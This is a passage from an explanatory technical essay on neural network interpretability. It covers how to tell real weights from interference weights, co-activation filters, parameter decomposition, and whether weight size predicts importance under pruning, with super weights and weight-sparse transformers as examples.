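Some of the weights that come from overlap are useful, like the one from "December" to "Christmas" in the WikiText autoencoders. The others are interference weights, which don't help with the task.

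### Telling real weights from interference

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of weight in small networks. They call the note very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Their first model is a ReLU autoencoder with tied weights that compresses 100 features, each active in 2% of examples, into 20 dimensions. They stopped training early because the unfinished model looked more like the language model that had given them the idea.

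They consider two definitions of an interference weight. One is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal weight the network would have if it did not need to compress its features. The other, which they mostly use, is based on how much the loss changes when a single effective weight is set to zero. The weight is real if the loss rises noticeably, and interference if the loss falls or stays about the same.

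For example, suppose a feature is active in 2% of examples, always alone and with value 1, and the network has no biases. If the weight from this feature to its own reconstruction is 1, removing that weight raises the average squared error by 0.02. If the weight from this feature to another feature's reconstruction is 0.2, removing it lowers the error by 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008, because the other feature's reconstruction should be zero.

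Olah and colleagues then trained a second model from a different random seed and compared the same weights in both. This is a sensible test because a weight that reflects the data should recur in networks trained on the same data. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights were independent, so a large one in the first model might be near zero or negative in the second. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights still did not.

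But it was an easy case, because when the features are unrelated, only the 100 weights from features to their own reconstructions can be real. Agreement between two networks also doesn't prove that a weight is real. Olah and colleagues mention settings in which both models learn the same arrangement of features, so their interference weights would agree too. Correlated features make this more likely, since in experiments by Stevinson and colleagues they led separately trained networks to learn similar feature directions.

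In the first model, the real weights are also larger than most of the interference, so a simple size threshold would separate the two fairly well. For a harder case, Olah and colleagues trained a network to compute ReLU(Ax + v) instead of copying its input. They put 128 features into 16 dimensions and used separate weights for compressing and reading them. In eight blocks of the matrix A, about 10% of the entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, and all other entries in A are zero. If the blocks are equal in size, the task requires only about 205 of the 16,384 effective weights.

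In this model, real and interference weights overlap strongly in size, so any size threshold either keeps interference weights or discards real ones. Some of the overlap comes from the task, because the ideal weights can be close to zero. Olah and colleagues also couldn't find a setting that kept all the properties they wanted once training had converged. But they had seen a similar overlap in a language model, in a feature for base64-encoded text.

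An appendix to the note studies two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occur together. In each example, two random features from one set are active, with values between 0 and 1. The weights between the sets vary more than the weights within them, and some are very large and negative. These weights do little harm because the rectifier filters out negative interference, as it does in antipodal pairs.

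These large weights reflect an extremely weak relation in the data. If each set is active half the time, two features from different sets have a correlation of about −0.008, because every feature is inactive in 99% of examples. Two features from the same set have a correlation of almost exactly zero. A reader who took the size of a negative weight as a measure of anticorrelation would greatly overestimate the anticorrelation.

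### Filters based on co-activation

Testing each weight by ablation takes too much compute for a large model. A dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion pairs, and each pair would need its own test on a large amount of text. Olah and colleagues therefore compare four scores that take less compute: the size of the weight, its average contribution to the target feature (expected attribution), a version of this average that gives more importance to examples where the target is strongly active, and how often the weight has any effect.

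The formulas for both attribution scores are in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, a study of language models at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers replaced parts of each model with a transcoder, a separate network that reproduces the output of hidden layers using a large dictionary of features, few of them active at once. If V is the effective weight from feature i to feature j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the two features, the scores are

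expected attribution = V × average of (aᵢ, counted only where aⱼ > 0)

target-weighted attribution = V × average of (aᵢaⱼ) / average of aⱼ

Both averages are taken over all tokens in a large sample of text, and tokens that do not count contribute zero. If the two features are never active together, both scores are zero, however large V is. The weight describes only the effect one feature would have on the other, so the co-activation statistic is needed to show whether that effect ever occurs.

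Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights of a feature that makes an 18-layer model name a game. Many of the largest weights connected it to unrelated concepts. Ranking by target-weighted attribution removed many of these and kept connections that made sense, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. Across a sample of 1,000 features, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. The researchers call this only suggestive, because a larger sample of tokens might have included cases where those weights matter.

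The correction, target-weighted attribution, multiplies a weight by a measure of how the features correlate, because the average of aᵢaⱼ is a covariance without the averages subtracted. A high score can therefore come almost entirely from the correlation, and Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights scored highly. The scores also handle inhibition badly. A negative weight can be strong enough to keep its target from ever being active at the same time as its source, in which case its score is zero and the filter discards it.

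### A rare but important connection

Averages over ordinary text can also hide a connection that matters only occasionally. In the table, every activation is either 0 or 1. The last row could describe a feature for a rare poison's name, which activates a more general feature for danger.

| Connection | Weight | Target active | Both active | Expected attribution | Target-weighted attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
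| Weak and common | 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Never used | 2 | 10% | never | 0 | 0 |
| Rare source, rare target | 2 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.00002 | 2 |
| Rare source, common target | 2 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.00002 | 0.002 |

Weight size can't distinguish the two rare connections from the one that is never used. Frequency and expected attribution rank both rare connections far below the weak, common one. Target-weighted attribution divides by how often the target is active, so it recovers the connection with a rare target, but it still gives the poison a low score.

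Even the ablation test would probably miss this connection. If removing it raised the loss by 5 on each token where the poison appears, the average loss would rise by only 0.00005. Olah and colleagues counted a weight in their toy model as real only if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. Their loss was on a different scale, but any fixed threshold on an average can miss connections that matter only rarely. They also report that the filters look much more promising when judged by the total loss effect of the weights they keep, rather than by the number of real weights they find, but that criterion favours connections that matter often.

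One remedy is to consider only the features that are active on a particular kind of data. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with simple addition problems, most of the remaining connections were interpretable from the weights alone. Text about poisons would similarly make the danger connection easy to find, but a researcher would have to know in advance to use that text.

### Interference in a trained language model

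In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found individual interference weights in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and it passes information between its parts through only 256 dimensions. They used a transcoder for the hidden neurons to rewrite the model as about 331 million effective weights among tokens, positions, features and predictions.

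On the direct path from the current token to the prediction, the largest weight from "IN" raises the probability that "utions" comes next, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The first-step formula of Im and colleagues, which applies to a model with a separate input for each token, would give such a pair a slightly negative weight. This is a counterexample to the claim that a large weight shows a relation in the data. It doesn't depend on whether a sparse autoencoder or transcoder found the right features, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

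The weight is the inner product of 256 trained numbers for "IN" and 256 for "utions". Training can't remove it without changing some of those numbers, and changing any of them would affect thousands of other connections.

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they ablate it, the same measure as in the toy model. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to a predicted token, this is

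effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the incoming signal and p is the probability the model gives to the token. A large weight has little effect if other paths have already made the token very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 5 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.0000125, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

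Some large weights were helpful, including the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text, which were on pieces of Chinese characters and the Chinese full stop. Across the model, however, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide than size to whether a weight was helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, the moderately effective were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the rest hardly affected the loss.

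Direct weights can leave out much of what determines a feature's response, as they do for a feature that detects line breaks. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position input from the attention layer almost exactly cancels them. The line-break token has only a weak positive weight. The direct weights with the most effect are mainly negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which stop the feature from responding when attention would otherwise activate it. As in a linear filter, the large weights cancel unwanted input rather than show what the feature detects.

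Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of the weights while raising the loss of 3.38 by only about 0.01. This did not leave the small set of readable connections they had hoped for. Nearly half of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is more than the number of parameters in the original model. The loss was still falling when training ended, so a fully trained model might have fewer harmful weights.

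Some networks may not have a small set of real connections to find. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute whether both inputs were on, for every pair of 100 on-or-off inputs. Only three inputs were on at a time, and the network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. In the trained network, each neuron gives every input a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random, and helps compute every output.

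For a given pair, the neurons fall into four groups, according to which of the two weights they give each input. The readout adds the groups that give both inputs the same weight and subtracts the groups that give them different weights. In Newgas's simplified version of this circuit, the output depends on both inputs, but the path products from either input to the output add up to zero, as they did for the product of two signs. The network learned a dense solution even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron.

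### Splitting up the parameters

Another approach divides the trained parameters themselves into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which searches for components, each the same size as the full list of parameters, that add up to the original network. The search minimizes the number of components used for each input and favors simple components, meaning ones that involve few layers and few directions within them.

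In a tied autoencoder with five features in two dimensions, the natural components are the five columns of the weight matrix W. The effective weights WᵀW are the 25 dot products between these columns. Five are products of a column with itself, which carry each feature to its own reconstruction, and the other 20 are interference. If only one feature is active, leaving out the other four columns removes the interference without noticeably changing the output.

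Braun and colleagues report that the method recovered the directions of these columns almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between the true columns and the matching components, and 0.996 for 40 features in 10 dimensions. The components were about 7% to 11% too short. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition could not have found all five columns, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular components. In another network, which computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function, although some components also carried part of a second function. Disabling half of the components at random did little damage if the components for the active inputs were kept.

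The results were sensitive to the settings, especially the number of components allowed per input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) does not fix this number in advance. Its method learns to predict how important each component is for an input, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then multiplies the component by a random number between that importance and 1. The output has to stay the same, so the method can give a low importance only to components the network doesn't need for that input. On the same two autoencoders, the cosine similarity was 1.000 and the lengths were correct to within about 1%.

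In the network with 100 functions, the older method split the output weights into about 100 components, one per function. Stochastic parameter decomposition, the newer method, corrected this, finding a single component that the network uses for every input. Its developers attribute the earlier result to a poorly chosen setting. Even in a toy model, therefore, a neat decomposition can be an artefact of the method.

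In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained the decomposition to withstand the most damaging ablation they could find of supposedly unnecessary components, instead of relying on random ablations. They report that the decomposition balances accuracy against the number of active components better than transcoders do, and that its components are about as interpretable. They also edited the parameters by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which they present as a proof of concept.

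Decomposition doesn't remove interference, however. Turner and colleagues point out that multiplying components from successive layers produces effective weights with the same kind of interference. Olah and colleagues also doubt that shared parameters are always a sum of separate parts. Suppose the network has to double both features of an antipodal pair. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would sum to 4.

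### Reasons to ignore interference, and reasons not to

The argument for ignoring interference weights is that they are a by-product of compression. If every pair of features had its own trainable weight, further training would remove most of the interference weights. Olah and colleagues think that real weights matter most for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think researchers can quite likely ignore interference for this purpose, but they are not fully convinced. Measurements by Turner and colleagues give this view some support. In their random sample, the total harm from harmful weights was about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones.

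But these are averages over ordinary text, and the network applies its interference weights to every input. In the example with 100 features in 20 dimensions, suppose that 50 other features each have a weight of 0.2 into one feature's reconstruction. Raising each of those 50 features by only 0.1 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the reconstruction, as much as fully activating the feature itself. An attacker can look for such combinations, so some researchers suspect that interference helps cause adversarial examples. The attacks that Stevinson and colleagues transferred between toy networks are consistent with this, but they don't show how much interference contributes to large models' vulnerability.

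A filter based on co-activation would discard many of the weights that such an attack exploits, because they matter only for combinations of features that are rare in ordinary data. This helps when explaining how a network handles typical text, but anyone predicting its behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs has to keep those weights, even though they reveal almost nothing about the training data.

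## Removing small weights

If a weight's size shows how much the network uses it, a trained network should keep working after we delete its small weights. Magnitude pruning, the simplest pruning method, tests this by setting the smallest weights to zero. Engineers prune networks to save memory and computation, but setting a weight to zero is also an ablation, so the results are evidence about how much the network uses those weights, though not direct evidence about correlations in the data.

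### One function, two rankings

Multiplying a rectifier neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, as the first section explained, but it can change which weight in the network is smallest. Suppose one input feeds two rectifier neurons without biases, A and B, and the network adds their weighted activations. For an input of 1, A contributes 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and B contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the output is 0.8. All three versions in the table compute this function before pruning.

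| Version | A, incoming | A, outgoing | B, incoming | B, outgoing | Output after deleting the smallest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A rescaled by 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both neurons balanced | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

In the original version, magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.1, which removes the neuron that supplies three quarters of the output. After the rescaling, it removes B instead.

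Weight decay favours the last version, because balancing A lowers its sum of squared weights from 36.01 to 1.2. The neuron that contributes less then also has the smaller weights. If a neuron has many weights, the penalty pushes the sum of squares of its incoming weights (and its bias, if the penalty covers it) towards the sum of squares of its outgoing weights. Without weight decay, training with very small steps preserves the initial random difference between these sums, so the ranking still depends partly on chance.

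Weight decay still leaves some freedom in the weights. In an attention layer, one matrix extracts information from a position and another writes it to the output. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that only the product of the two matrices affects the network's output. Rotating the signals between them, as in the two-layer linear network, changes neither this product nor the sum of squared weights, so the penalty is the same for every rotated version.

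### What deleting a weight costs

A better score than size would estimate how much the loss rises when we delete a weight. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from the early 1990s, does this by approximating the loss near its minimum. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so for a small change δ in the weights,

rise in loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

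Deleting weight q means that its entry in δ must equal −w_q. The other entries are free, so we choose them to keep the loss as low as possible. The best δ under this condition satisfies

Hδ = μe_q

where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere, and μ is a number that we still have to find. Solving for δ gives μ times the q-th column of H⁻¹. Its q-th entry is μ[H⁻¹]_qq, which has to equal −w_q, so μ = −w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. Substituting this δ into the approximation gives

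cost of deleting weight q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

The formula divides the squared weight by the corresponding diagonal entry of H⁻¹. If we rescale a weight by 10, both grow by a factor of 100, so the estimated increase in loss from removing the weight does not change. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on units or on how scale is divided between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

For a linear model whose loss is half the squared error, the approximation is exact, and H is the covariance matrix of the inputs if each input has mean zero. In that case 1/[H⁻¹]_qq is the variance of the part of input q that the other inputs can't predict. Deleting a weight raises the loss little if the weight is small, if its input varies little, or if the other inputs predict that input well.

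The two-channel classifier from the section on correlated inputs shows how badly size can do. Its weights, fitted by least squares to labels of +1 and −1, are about 0.56 on the informative channel and 1.12 on the suppressor. The diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 0.15/0.4005 ≈ 0.37 and 3.27/0.4005 ≈ 8.16, so the costs are

0.56²/(2 × 0.37) ≈ 0.42 and 1.12²/(2 × 8.16) ≈ 0.08

Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight, which raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.50, the same as for a model that always predicts zero. Without the first weight, there is no noise for the suppressor to cancel, so the best weight on the suppressor is zero. Deleting the suppressor's weight instead raises the loss only to 0.16, about a fifth of the increase.

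A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so large models need a method that takes less computation. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a score called *Wanda*, which is the size of each weight multiplied by the size of its input. The input's size is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a sample of text. The method compares scores only between weights that feed the same output. In the two-channel example, we can use the root-mean-square input, which gives the same ranking.

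| Score | Informative channel | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Size of the weight × size of the input | 1.02 | 0.44 |
| Rise in loss, other weight fixed | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Rise in loss, other weight readjusted | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Multiplying each weight's magnitude by its input's size gives the Wanda score, which puts the two weights in the right order because half its square equals the rise in loss when one weight is removed and the other stays fixed. Unlike Optimal Brain Surgeon, the score leaves out the correlations between inputs, which determine how far the remaining weights can compensate.

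When two inputs are nearly identical, the best weight to delete can depend on whether the other weights are readjusted afterwards. Suppose two standardised inputs each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target and 0.95 with each other, and a third input, uncorrelated with both, has a correlation of 0.2 with the target. The weights are about 0.31, 0.31 and 0.20. Wanda deletes the third, which raises the loss by 0.02. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one of the first two and increases the other to 0.60, which raises the loss by less than 0.005. Without that readjustment, deleting one of the first two would raise the loss by 0.047, so Wanda's choice would be better.

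Even the full formula has limits in a deep network. It assumes training has reached a minimum and the change is small. Also, the increases in loss from deleting weights separately don't add up to the increase from deleting them together. With exact copies, H has no inverse, and either copy can be deleted without raising the loss, but deleting both could ruin the model.

### How far pruning can go

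Despite these objections, magnitude pruning works very well on image classifiers if training continues afterwards. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested several pruning methods on CIFAR-10 in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*. One method deletes the smallest weights of a trained network, then retrains the remaining weights from their learned values, repeating the original learning-rate schedule. They compared it with Optimal Brain Damage, a predecessor of Optimal Brain Surgeon that uses only the diagonal of the Hessian. The table shows test accuracy for two standard image networks.

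| Weights removed | ResNet32, by size | ResNet32, Optimal Brain Damage | VGG19, by size | VGG19, Optimal Brain Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.62% | 93.70% | 93.70% |
| 90% | 94.14% | 94.17% | 94.14% | 93.74% |
| 95% | 93.02% | 93.29% | 93.99% | 93.58% |
| 98% | 90.83% | 90.31% | 10.00% | 93.49% |

When up to 95% of the weights are removed, choosing them by size works about as well as using the more principled score. At 98%, VGG19 pruned by size falls to the accuracy of random guessing, possibly because a single size threshold for the whole network can remove every weight in a layer. When Su and colleagues fixed the share of weights to keep in each layer and used size only to choose among weights in the same layer, VGG19 reached 93.52% accuracy. Comparing sizes within a layer is evidently safer than comparing them between layers.

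These networks suited the method because they had many more weights than the task required, Su and colleagues trained them with weight decay, and retraining could repair some of the damage. Accuracy after retraining therefore proves only that the network could learn to do without the deleted weights, not that those weights were unused in the original network.

Some evidence suggests that small weights carry little of what a network has learned. In *Search Spaces for Neural Model Training*, Stosic and Stosic (2021) tracked the weights of an image classifier, ResNet50, through training and compared the quarter that ended up largest with the rest. The large weights stayed correlated with their own earlier values over much of the training, as if the data had kept pushing them in the same direction. The small ones moved almost at random. Stosic and Stosic conclude that small weights store no useful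 representations and mainly provide extra degrees of freedom during training. On this view, a network may need its small weights to reach a good solution but work without them afterwards.

Pruning harms language models more, partly because retraining them takes so much compute that researchers usually skip it. The usual measure of the harm is perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, which is 1 for perfect predictions and rises as they get worse. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), magnitude pruning routinely gave the highest perplexity of the methods tested, so high that the study dropped it from further analysis. Wanda and SparseGPT (which adapts the idea of Optimal Brain Surgeon to large models) kept perplexity close to the original for most models, but Wanda raised Falcon 7B's from 19.93 to 85.68.

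Moderate magnitude pruning still works on language models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that 30% to 50% of a pretrained transformer's weights can be removed without retraining. Within that range, simple magnitude pruning matched methods that need much more computation, but performance collapses beyond a sharp threshold.

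Setting scattered weights to zero saves little time on ordinary hardware, so other methods remove whole parts of a model. Removing the same share of weights this way lowers accuracy more. With the method in *PIP* (2025), removing 12.5% of OPT-6.7B, an open language model, raised its perplexity from 13.2 to 15.6, and removing 31.2% raised it to 35.3. The method doesn't rank individual weights by size, so its results are a reference point for pruning in general but don't test pruning by magnitude.

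### Randomly chosen connections

Successful pruning has encouraged the stronger belief that the positions of the large weights reveal a structure suited to the task. In the "lottery ticket" procedure, which relies on this belief, researchers train a network, keep only the largest weights, reset them to their random starting values and train them again. If the positions matter, this smaller network should learn better than one with randomly placed connections.

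Su and colleagues tested this by randomly rearranging the surviving connections within each layer, keeping the number per layer the same. Accuracy did not drop. It also did not drop when they chose the connections using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained on the real data. They then chose connections entirely at random, using a simple rule that keeps a smaller share of the weights in deeper layers. On CIFAR-10, ResNet32 pruned this way reached 92.97%, 91.60% and 89.10% accuracy with 90%, 95% and 98% of its weights removed, compared with 92.61%, 91.37% and 88.92% for the lottery ticket procedure.

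This result shows only that the positions of large weights help little when a network has to start training again. A trained network also has the learned values, and Su and colleagues got a different result when they kept them. Shuffling the surviving values among the surviving positions in each layer lowered ResNet32's accuracy at 90% removal from 94.14% to 92.38%, roughly the level of the lottery ticket procedure. Using only half the training images to decide which weights to remove lowered it to 93.01%. So the learned weights do contain information from the data, but it lies in the values together with their positions.

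Some connections may also be better to keep than the ones magnitude selects. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) introduces a method that chooses connections by learning a probability of keeping each one. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, its choices consistently beat the same number of connections shuffled within each layer, especially when few remained, and also beat a version that kept the least probable connections. The advantage seems to come from which connections it kept within each layer, since it kept about the same share of each layer as competing methods.

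### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Magnitude pruning leaves the largest weights in place, so its success can't show whether all of them matter. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most of the largest weights hardly matter, but a few are indispensable. They deleted one particular weight from Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and separately deleted 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than that one.

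| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Without the one "super weight" | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |

The super weight is in the model's third layer, in the matrix that maps the hidden neurons' activations back to the main stream of signals. One of the matrix's inputs is already unusually large, and the super weight amplifies it into an enormous activation. Later layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so this activation persists through the rest of the model. Deleting the weight shrinks the activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation, average accuracy recovered to 50.09%, so the loss of the activation accounts for less than half of the damage.

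Removing the super weight shifts the model's predictions towards common function words and punctuation. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, and that of a comma rises about tenfold. When continuing a text that contrasts a hot summer with winter, the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

The activation has the same magnitude and position for every prompt, so it doesn't covary with anything. The model depends heavily on the super weight, but the weight's role is closer to that of a bias, and it doesn't record a relation between particular words.

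Size is also a poor way to find such weights. Yu and colleagues look for spikes in the activations entering and leaving the matrix, which takes a single prompt. Most of the models they examined have three or fewer super weights, and they found no more than six in any model. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletions in five models at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity rose drastically in all five, including from 13 to about 48,000 in OLMo-1B. The same nine weights in that model produced the largest spikes in each of 1,000 text samples.

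Subramanian and colleagues then deleted the two largest weights from the same kind of matrix in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. The largest weights in one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83). They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal, but they chose the weights in these five models by size alone. The models could have super weights that a search for activation spikes would find. The experiment does show that the largest weights in a language model are not always important.

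### When size tracks the importance of neurons

Whether weight size reflects a whole neuron's contribution depends on the network and its training. In the digit classifiers of Dixit and colleagues, the two were barely related in networks trained without a penalty and with no more than about 50 neurons, which was just enough for the task. They were related in networks that were larger or trained with a penalty.

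Dixit and colleagues' ablations of 200-neuron networks suggest why. With an L1 penalty or weight decay, removing the 40 neurons that contributed most reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without a penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to about 50%, and removing the other 160 reduced it slightly. The penalties had made accuracy depend on a few neurons and had shrunk the weights of the rest. The researchers offer this as one possible explanation and say that learning rates, starting weights and the data could also affect the relation.

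At the end of training, the balance between weight decay and the gradient from the data points to the same conclusion, because a weight stays large only if the gradient offsets the decay. Also, pruning can find a spare neuron only if the network has one.

### Networks trained to have few weights

Pruning an ordinary network leaves a smaller network that may be just as hard to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead removed weights during training. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

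This method selects connections by weight size, but it doesn't assume that small weights are already unimportant. Training still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a deleted connection can return if its update is large enough, and the remaining weights keep adjusting to the deletions. The network has to learn a solution that works with few connections. Because each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places, there is also less room for interference weights.

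To measure how readable the result was, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on Python code. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

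The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The signs of the weights can be interpreted almost directly. But these components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so even here most of the connections serve other purposes.

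A second circuit provided a stronger test, because Gao and colleagues could use its weights to predict a mistake on inputs they had not yet tried. The model has to decide whether a list in the code ends with one closing bracket or two. The circuit suggests that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If so, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

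Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights in such models have a simple role across ordinary text, without choosing a task first. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for recognising those places. They considered a rule good if keeping the weight only where the rule applied recovered most of the lost performance, and deleting the weight only there recovered little. The rule also had to work on text the language model had not seen, and to apply to no more than half of the positions.

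| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code, from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

One weight in the Python model, for instance, matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero incoming weights, several of which matter for numbers with a particular digit count. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss had a reliable rule describing when they matter. The percentages may be too low because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, and they also depend on which language model writes the rules. Knowing when a weight matters also doesn't fully explain what it computes.

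Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a given total number of weights, making the model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the total improves this trade-off, but they have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

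Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with linear maps that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary. They also caution that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches the model's real computation, so a small circuit that performs the task may still differ from the one the full model uses.
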